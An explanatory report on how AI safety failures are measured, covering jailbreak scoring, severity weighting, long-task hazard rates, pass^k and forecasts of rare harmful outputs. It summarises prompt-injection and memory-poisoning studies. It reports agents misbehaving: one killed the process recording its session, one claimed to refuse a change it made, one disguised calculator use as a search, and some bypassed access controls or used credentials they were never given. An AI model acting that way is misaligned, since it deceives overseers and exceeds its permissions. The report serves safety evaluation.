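A refusal scores 0. An answer with the top rating for specificity and the middle rating for convincingness scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues gave these scoring instructions to Qwen3-30B for their third procedure and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT because many published jailbreaks with high success rates produced little of use to an attacker. They had people rate 1,361 answers and compared the ratings with those of automatic judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher than people did on average, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.01 higher. The search also tended to rank jailbreak methods in the opposite order to people. This is partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training often made the model less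 capable, so it cooperated but answered badly.

The score suits requests for instructions, since vague or wrong instructions are of little use. It suits harassment less well because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, an abusive message can do harm without containing accurate or practical information. The score also measures how much an answer helps the attacker, not how bad the result would be, so complete guides to cheating in an online exam and to poisoning a water supply would both score 1.

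### Equal success rates, unequal harm

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested whether false instructions hidden in medical documents could lead models to give dangerous advice. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for potential harm to a patient. A score of 2 or more counted as a successful attack, and a score of 3 or more also counted as severe harm.

| Model, without extra defences | ASR (harm of 2 or more) | Severe harm (3 or more) |
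|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Qwen and Llama have the same ASR, but Llama gave severely harmful answers in 24 of 64 cases and Qwen in one. A hospital that chose by ASR alone would have no reason to prefer Qwen to Llama. Mixtral has the highest ASR, yet its rate of severe harm is less than half of Llama's.

The size of the gap is uncertain because 27% of the judge's outputs across all the tests were unreadable, and Lee and colleagues counted those as the worst case. Some of Llama's 24 severe cases may therefore be formatting failures by the judge. When Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with two other judge models, one ranked the study's 13 models for severe harm similarly to the original judge (a rank correlation of 0.86), but the other agreed much less (0.46).

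Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, make the same argument about agents that store notes in a memory and act on them later. They ran each task once with a clean memory and once after an attacker had altered it, and compared the loss, which is the share of the task's requirements that the agent failed to meet:

severity = mean of (loss with altered memory − loss with clean memory)

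In this study, the attack success rate (ASR) counts only tasks that succeeded with the clean memory and failed with the altered one. It doesn't measure how much the outcome changed or count tasks that went better after the alteration. One attack on GPT-4o had an ASR of 10.6%, but the mean loss fell by 0.136, so the agent did better on average with the altered memory. Zou and colleagues also compared ways of choosing from a fixed set of alterations. Choosing for a high ASR raised it by 17.8 points over a random choice but raised the mean loss by only 0.013. Choosing for severity raised the mean loss by 0.100.

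Their loss still gives every requirement of a task the same weight. If a task has two requirements, paying a refund to the wrong person and forgetting to send a confirmation each add 0.5 to the loss.

### The dispute over weights

As with the warehouse robots, severity weights can change which of two language models looks safer. Suppose testers send two models 1,000 requests each and sort the harmful answers into three classes:

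| Class | Weight | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as an insult | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Serious, such as a usable scam message | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Grave, such as usable instructions for a weapon | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful answers | | 60 | 20 |
| Weighted total | | 240 | 470 |

Q is safer by the binary rate, at 2% against 6%. P is safer by the weighted score, at 0.24 per request against 0.47.

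The case for weighting harmful answers by severity is that some do more harm than others, and that a binary rate also uses weights, since it counts every harmful answer as 1. Few people would defend giving an insult the same weight as weapon instructions if a tester stated that choice openly.

The objection is that no measurement can show how many insults are as bad as one set of weapon instructions. That is a value judgement, and people disagree about it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) weighted questions about building rules from 1 to 3 by their importance for safety. A blind re-rating agreed poorly with the original weights (kappa of 0.23). The disagreement would have mattered little there, since weighting changed the error rate by only about half a percentage point on average.

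The weight given to a grave answer can change whether P or Q scores as safer. With the other weights unchanged, the two models tie when that weight is about 23. Q's developer could choose 20 and P's developer 30, and each could claim to have the safer model. Choosing the weights before the test prevents this kind of tuning, but the weights are just as arbitrary.

As with car crashes, a weighted total lets a model offset grave harms by avoiding minor ones. *SHARP* (2026) raises a related concern that average scores for social harms can hide how the harm is distributed.

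Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that even well-chosen severity weights leave out how likely someone is to carry out the harm. They multiply severity by that likelihood. A scam message is ready to send, while a weapon may need rare materials and skill, so this would bring their scores closer together. But someone has to estimate the likelihood too, and it depends on who is asking, since a well-funded group can afford costs that would stop almost anyone else.

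### Reporting each class separately

Testers can avoid the dispute by publishing a separate rate for each severity class, much as aviation regulators set a separate limit for each class of failure. Nguyen and colleagues favour this approach and want severity, compliance and the cost of an attack reported side by side, because a single indicator can hide what each contributes. *HarmProfile* goes further, collecting more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 leading models and describing each model's risk by the content, severity and variety of its failures.

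Separate figures can sometimes settle a ranking without any weights. For each level of severity, count the answers that are at least that bad. If one model has a lower count at every level, it gets the better weighted score under any weights that increase with severity. P and Q don't pass this test:

| Severity | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse | 60 | 20 |
| Serious or worse | 10 | 10 |
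| Grave | 1 | 4 |

The choice between P and Q depends on the use. A homework site for children might reject P because of its 50 insults, while a company offering a chemistry assistant to the public should worry more about Q's four gravely harmful answers.

The grave class also has the fewest cases, so a difference between one and four in 1,000 could easily be chance. If a judge wrongly put 0.4% of safe answers in the grave class, it would add about four false cases to each model's count, as many as Q's real ones. People should therefore read every answer the judge puts in that class before anyone relies on the figure. This takes little time because there are so few.

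## Long agent tasks: failure per step and failure per task

A jailbreak test usually ends after one answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before finishing a task. Long tests are slow and expensive, so an operator often has to predict how an agent will perform on long tasks from its record on short ones. The simplest way is to apply the formula for repeated tries to the agent's steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failing, the formula gives a failure rate of about 2% for a 20-step task and about 63% for a 1,000-step task.

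Even if the formula is right, a small test gives an imprecise forecast. Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks of 20 steps each and four fail. The measured failure rate is 2%, with a 95% range of about 0.6% to 5%. A 1,000-step task is as long as 50 of these tasks, so its predicted failure rate ranges from about 24% to 92%.

The forecast can be much further off if the risk changes during the task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If it is 0.1% for the first 20 steps and 0.01% after that, a 1,000-step task fails 11% of the time. If it rises to 0.5% after step 20, the task fails 99% of the time. A 20-step test would show a failure rate of about 2% in either case.

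### A half-life for agents

Much of the argument about hazard rates uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rated software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best model at that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

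Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from:

horizon at p ÷ horizon at 50% = ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

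For an 80% success rate the ratio is 0.32, which predicts a task length of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasonably close to the measured 15 minutes. The ratio is about 1/7 for 90%, 1/70 for 99% and 1/700 for 99.9%, so each added nine of reliability cuts the feasible task length about tenfold. Ord suggested that a long task may be a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

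In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

chance of success on a task of length t = e^(−(t ÷ λ)^k)

λ sets the scale, and k sets how the hazard changes. It is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. The difference matters most far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a horizon of one hour, the two curves predict:

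| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain". Operators who need a failure rate well below 1% would have to extrapolate further.

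### Easy tasks, hard tasks and a misleading curve

METR's success curve compares different tasks, though, and doesn't track how the risk of failure changes during any one task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from the curve whether this risk, called the hazard, falls as a task goes on.

A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and each kind has a constant hazard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each ten minutes of an easy task and a 50% chance for a hard one.

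| Task length | Success, easy | Success, hard | Average success | Apparent risk in the last ten minutes | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% | 53% |
| 20 min | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% | 36% |
| 30 min | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% | 27% |
| 40 min | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% | 22% |

The average risk falls from 30% to 16% as the agent works because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks that remain are mainly easy ones. The drop doesn't show that the risk falls during any one task. Demographers have long known this effect, and Ord raised the possibility in a footnote in 2025.

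Zhao proves that METR's type of curve can always come from a mixture of constant hazards if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at that limit, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The same curve can even come from tasks whose hazards all rise, if the tasks vary enough in difficulty.

Running each task more than once helps separate these explanations. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed (this k is not the k of the Weibull curve). In the example, pass^2 for 40-minute tasks is 22%. If all 40-minute tasks were equally hard, each with a 36% chance of success, pass^2 would be 13%. The gap between 22% and 13% shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. With constant hazards, pass^2 at one length equals the single-run success rate at twice that length. In the table, pass^2 at 10 minutes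 and the single-run rate at 20 minutes are both 53%, and pass^2 at 20 minutes and the single-run rate at 40 minutes are both 36%.

Zhao applied a general version of this rule to METR's data and found no significant evidence that hazards fall as a task goes on. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the main analysis pointed to rising hazards for nine of the ten strongest models, but this was true of none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

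### The same steps in a longer task

Repeated runs don't test whether the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. If longer tasks are harder from the start, their final results can look the same as if the chance of failure at each step rose during the task. To tell the two apart, a tester has to give the agent the same opening steps in tasks of different lengths and record whether it is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

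Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic, where each answer feeds into the next. The 48-step version of a problem began with the same 24 steps as the short version. Each of the four experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs per problem at each length. Zhao registered the analysis plans in advance. The last column shows how much less often the model got the shared steps right when they were part of the longer task.

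| Experiment | Model | Steps, short and long | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| 2, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| 2, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

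In the second experiment, with the recommended settings, the model failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of cases when the task ended there, but in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The failure rate from the short task would therefore have been too low an estimate for the long one, even on the steps they share. In every experiment, at least some problems were also riskier in the second half of the long version than in the first.

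Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Asking for more steps with the lists unchanged made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. An operator could split long jobs in the same way, but would need a way to check the intermediate result.

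The experiments tested two fairly small open models on arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents at work. They do show that the assumption can fail in a way that makes short tests too optimistic.

### Two measurements of the decline

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, and ran each task three times with each of two agent designs, for 23,392 episodes in all. With the standard design, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. It was 52.1% on tasks of over two hours.

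Scores depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. On a scale that gives partial credit, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores hardly changed (0.74 to 0.71). Some document tasks that take people 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, so human time is a poor guide to the number of steps.

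Some models also performed about equally well on short tasks but differed on long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks and 34% of the longest, while Mistral 24B succeeded on 74% and 56%. Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest, but this is less certain because a second table in their paper ranks it fourth at both lengths.

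They conclude that success falls faster than a constant risk per step would predict. For Qwen3 30B, they treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33%, but they observed 22%. However, those tasks take people at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and a factor of six would predict 19%, which is below the observed rate. Even with a factor of four, the strongest models do better than predicted. DeepSeek V3 succeeded 85% of the time, compared with a predicted 74%.

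In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) controlled the number of steps directly, across 10,664 runs of nine models on four kinds of artificial task, all with answers a program can check. In the most agent-like task, the model had to follow a hidden chain, calling a tool at each link to find the next.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
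| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

These are old models, and the percentages seem to come from only 15 runs per entry, so the shape of the decline is more useful than the exact rates. Mittal finds that a constant risk per step fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it clearly doesn't fit Qwen2.5-72B here. At a constant risk, the model's 87% success rate over 8 steps would fall to 76% over 16, but it fell to 13%.

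Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But the hazard is the chance of failure at each step among runs that have not yet failed, and these averages appear to include steps after the first mistake. If one error causes errors in later steps, accuracy falls through the run even when the hazard is constant.

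The study's projections for longer tasks need even more care. Mittal gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and says the projections follow from it:

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 multiplied by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 2% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 30 | 30% | less than one in a million |
| 100 | 24% | practically zero |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Mittal raised each model's reliability on each task to the relevant power before averaging. If half the model-task combinations had a reliability of 0.98 and half 0.24, the mean reliability would be 0.61, but the average success over eight steps would be 43%. The 24% at 100 steps would then come from a few combinations that almost never fail, much as the easy tasks dominate the right-hand end of METR's curve. Neither column would predict the reliability of one particular agent, so its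 operator would need to measure it.

Mittal and Zhao seem to disagree about whether long inputs cause the decline. Mittal found that shortening the context made the decline steeper, and concluded that the number of steps is the cause. But shortening the context removed part of the agent's record of its own work, whereas Zhao varied how much material the task itself contained. An agent could easily do worse both when it loses part of that record and when it has too much material to search.

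### Mistakes an agent can't take back

All of these studies measure failure to finish the task, but an agent can finish the task and still cause harm. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Over 100 steps, it fails the task about 10% of the time, although it makes at least one mistake in 63% of runs. The 10% is the relevant figure if the mistakes are typing errors in a draft, but if they are emails sent to the wrong person, the relevant figure is 63% because the repair comes too late.

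*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) therefore counts a run as unsafe from the first violation onwards, even if the agent later restores everything. It measures the hazard per safety-critical opportunity, much like the triggered events used for robot arms. If the chance of a violation is at least ε at every opportunity, whatever has happened before, then:

chance of no violation over n opportunities ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

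If an agent that has been safe so far has at least a 1% chance of failing at each opportunity (ε = 1%), its chance of getting through 100 opportunities safely is at most 37%, even if the opportunities aren't independent. A 1,000-step task with three opportunities to fail may be safer than a 50-step task with thirty.

An agent can complete a task and still do irreversible damage that the success rate doesn't show. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) includes an audit that found 65 unsafe actions in agents' runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. One agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

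Training an agent to finish more tasks can make it less safe. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents long tasks that they could not complete without breaking a written rule. Making the agents more persistent, which developers want for long tasks, raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The rate stayed high when the user was silent or agreed, and returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the reason behind each action before allowing the next.

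### Violations in whole runs and at single steps

Several 2026 benchmarks report unsafe successes by software agents:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Task completed | Completed with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) | coding | 95.1% | 58.2% |
| *OSGuard* (2026) | operating a computer | 100% | 37.8% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) | office tasks | 89.2% | 11.4% |

The differences between the rows depend largely on how the testers chose the tasks. VeriHarm-Bench kept only cases in which a weaker agent had already finished the task and done harm, so its 58.2% does not estimate how often coding agents do harm in ordinary work. The 11.4% includes ambiguous requests. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs also changed something without permission.

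Rates per step have a problem with denominators when a safety filter can block actions. *CORA* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone apps, defines two:

- harm rate = (harmful steps carried out) ÷ (all steps)
- harm rate among executed steps = (harmful steps carried out) ÷ (steps carried out)

Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 proposed steps are harmful, and a filter blocks half of all steps at random. About five harmful steps get through, so the share of proposed steps that are harmful and get executed falls from 10% to about 5%. The share of executed steps that are harmful stays at about 10%, which correctly shows that the filter doesn't distinguish harmful steps from safe ones.

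OSGuard tests filters both on single actions and over whole runs. In the whole-run test, a filter that checked each action reduced unsafe completions only from 37.8% to 33.3% of runs, and safe successes stayed at 62.2%. These percentages are consistent with 45 runs. The filter made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been going well.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether violations become more likely during a run. Agents moved files in a simulated folder but were not supposed to move locked ones. Announcements sometimes changed which files were locked. After the first change, agents that answered directly broke the rule increasingly often as the run continued. Agents that reasoned before acting broke it at a low rate throughout.

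The direct agents even made mistakes with files whose status had never changed. When acting directly, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 12.8% of its attempts to move such files, compared with at most 0.4% when it reasoned first. A short test could therefore give a usable rate for the reasoning agent but would underestimate the risk for the direct one. Robot arms also became riskier per opportunity on longer tasks.

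### Getting it right every time

A success rate from single runs doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Pass^k does, and a tester can estimate it for each task from n runs with c successes:

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of the n runs)

If six of eight runs succeed, pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. The tester then averages over tasks. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier benchmark that Khanal and colleagues cite, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs but in all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%, so the agent could do some tasks almost every time and was unreliable on others.

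The same measure works for safety, with "no violation" in place of "success". *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 ordinary office requests, each with a hidden risk. In one, the agent had to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance without revealing the reason on a calendar the whole company could see. Each agent tried each task five times, and stopping to ask the user counted as safe.

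| Model | Tasks with no violation in five attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.1% |

If a task counts as safe when at least one of five attempts is safe, DeepSeek moves ahead of Gemini, at 51.8% against 46.4%. Gemini was more consistent, with more tasks on which it was always safe and more on which it was never safe. The stricter measure is more relevant because an operator can't usually run an agent five times and keep only the safe attempt, since the other four may already have sent the invitation.

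The judge was another language model, and its false alarms add up over the five attempts, as they do in jailbreak tests. Li and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of a sample. They also selected tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often got wrong, so the scores describe difficult cases, not typical office work.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) detected damage without judges by comparing a business database before and after each run. In 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 tasks, no model did damage on every attempt at any task. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage frequent but not certain, so this result may not apply to other kinds of work. On BARC-Bench, by contrast, Gemini broke a rule in all five attempts on 54% of the tasks.

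In one task, the agent needed a board's approval before making a change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but said it had refused, so a judge who read only its messages would have scored those runs as safe. The benchmark's original checker counted 21 of 58 damaging runs on this task as successes because it checked only whether certain fields had the right values.

Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of its 32 runs on the same task, or 16%. At that rate, a single test run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, and a tester would need 18 runs to have more than a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once. If the true risk were 1% per run, the tester would need 299 runs.

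## Language models in use: rates per message, per user and in total

A tester can find a 1% failure rate with a few hundred runs, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can cause widespread harm at rates thousands of times lower. How large the problem looks depends on whether failures are counted per message, per user or in total.

The shares in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which gives figures per user and per message for signs of mental-health crises in ChatGPT conversations. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, slightly below the total in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

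| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added together.

The per-user rate is higher because a single message is enough to put a user in the count, while everything else that people type dilutes the per-message rate. If both rates use the same definition, they are linked by how much people write:

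share of users ÷ share of messages = (messages per user) ÷ (flagged messages per flagged user)

For psychosis or mania, the ratio is 7. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, the average flagged user sends 10 that show signs of a crisis. But the 0.01% is rounded and could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 15.

The ratio of 3 for suicide can't be read this way because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan. Under the broader definition, the share of users would probably be well above 0.15%.

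A health service that wants to know how many people might need a crisis line should use the per-user figure. An engineer building a filter to read every message needs the per-message figure, because the filter should flag about 5 in 10,000 messages. Neither figure gives the number of people who show signs of suicidal intent over a year. That total would be 1.2 million if the same people show signs every week, and 62 million if they are different people each week.

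A message can also be too small a unit for detecting danger. In a later update on recognising the risk of self-harm or harm to others, OpenAI notes that signs of it can be spread over many messages that look ordinary on their own.

All of these estimates depend on an automated judge, whose false alarms can outnumber the real cases. A judge that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce the entire 0.01% rate for psychosis or mania even if there were no real cases. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

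### Users in distress and bad responses

A user in distress is not a violation by the model. The violation, if there is one, is in the response:

bad responses per message = (share of messages that show distress) × (share of those that get a bad response)

OpenAI published the share of messages that show distress, but not how often ChatGPT's responses to them in ordinary use fail to comply fully with OpenAI's guidelines. It gave only the relative improvement after an update to GPT-5 and scores on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

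| Topic | Bad responses on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations for their high likelihood of producing bad responses, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than 9%. Multiplying the 9% by the 1.2 million people in the first table, which gives 108,000, is therefore not a valid way to estimate how many people a week get a bad response about suicide.

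The 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so it isn't enough to work out the number of bad responses either. If 1.2 million people each received one response a week, there would be 42,000 bad responses a week at the 3.5% rate and 4,200 at the 0.35% rate.

Experts also disagree about which responses are bad. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so the verdict on roughly a quarter of them depends on the rater.

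### Failures too rare for a test to catch

Some failures are much rarer than these. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of catching it, but a billion conversations will contain about 1,000 such answers. By the 3/n rule, a test of that size that finds no failures rules out only rates above 0.03%, so there could still be up to 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations.

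In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on any one try. This gives more information than recording only whether the query produced the behaviour once. Like a constraint margin for a robot arm, it measures how close the system came to a violation even when nothing went wrong.

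The forecast has four steps:

1. Collect some test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in real use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the top 1 in n queries, where n is the number expected in real use.

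If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only the top 1 in n queries reach, the straight line amounts to a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−β)

The line fixes the values of c and β. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the exponent halves each time, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1:

| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the riskiest query |
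|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who sent 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but could still predict from the trend in the first two rows that a product receiving 100,000 queries will get one that works a tenth of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is straight. Their method extrapolates to more requests, whereas Feng and colleagues forecast jailbreak success over more tries of the same requests.

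### How good the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results from larger ones. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling many full answers.

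Forecasts based on 900 queries predicted the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Errors that large matter less than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities are tiny, and mistaking one in a billion for one in a million makes little practical difference.

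The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

A smaller but more realistic test used full answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for useful instructions. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about when the riskiest query would work in more than half of attempts.

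Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, using the formula for repeated tries with a separate probability for each query. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one, so a search for prompts that reliably break the model would miss the risk. Their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

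The method relies heavily on ten data points, so an unlucky sample can change the line's slope. The sample may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

A more basic problem is that the test queries must resemble the real ones. If attackers discover a new trick after release, or the product reaches people who use it differently, the riskiest queries come from a source that nobody sampled, and a curve fitted to the old queries can't account for them.

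### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer with an existing product can take its test queries from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next response. Another model then grades the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast by grading responses from real traffic in the same way.

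The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. They compared the replays with "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is about the rate expected by chance.

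The replays can also be used to forecast the actual rate, which a set of hard prompts can't do directly. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. The rate forecast from the replays was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. In a billion responses, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the software used for the replays and the live product. They calculate that without those differences, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

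The replays did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. They were closer to the true rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but were no better on average. They were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can tell before release which rates will change.

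Replaying conversations can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations.

Outside researchers usually can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Results from the public chats correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given measure 64% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing a product.

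### Incident counts

Replays and forecasts mostly concern chat. For agents, much of the public evidence from 2026 consists of incidents that developers chose to disclose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 on OpenAI's disclosure page by October 16. In some, agents bypassed access controls or used credentials nobody had given them.

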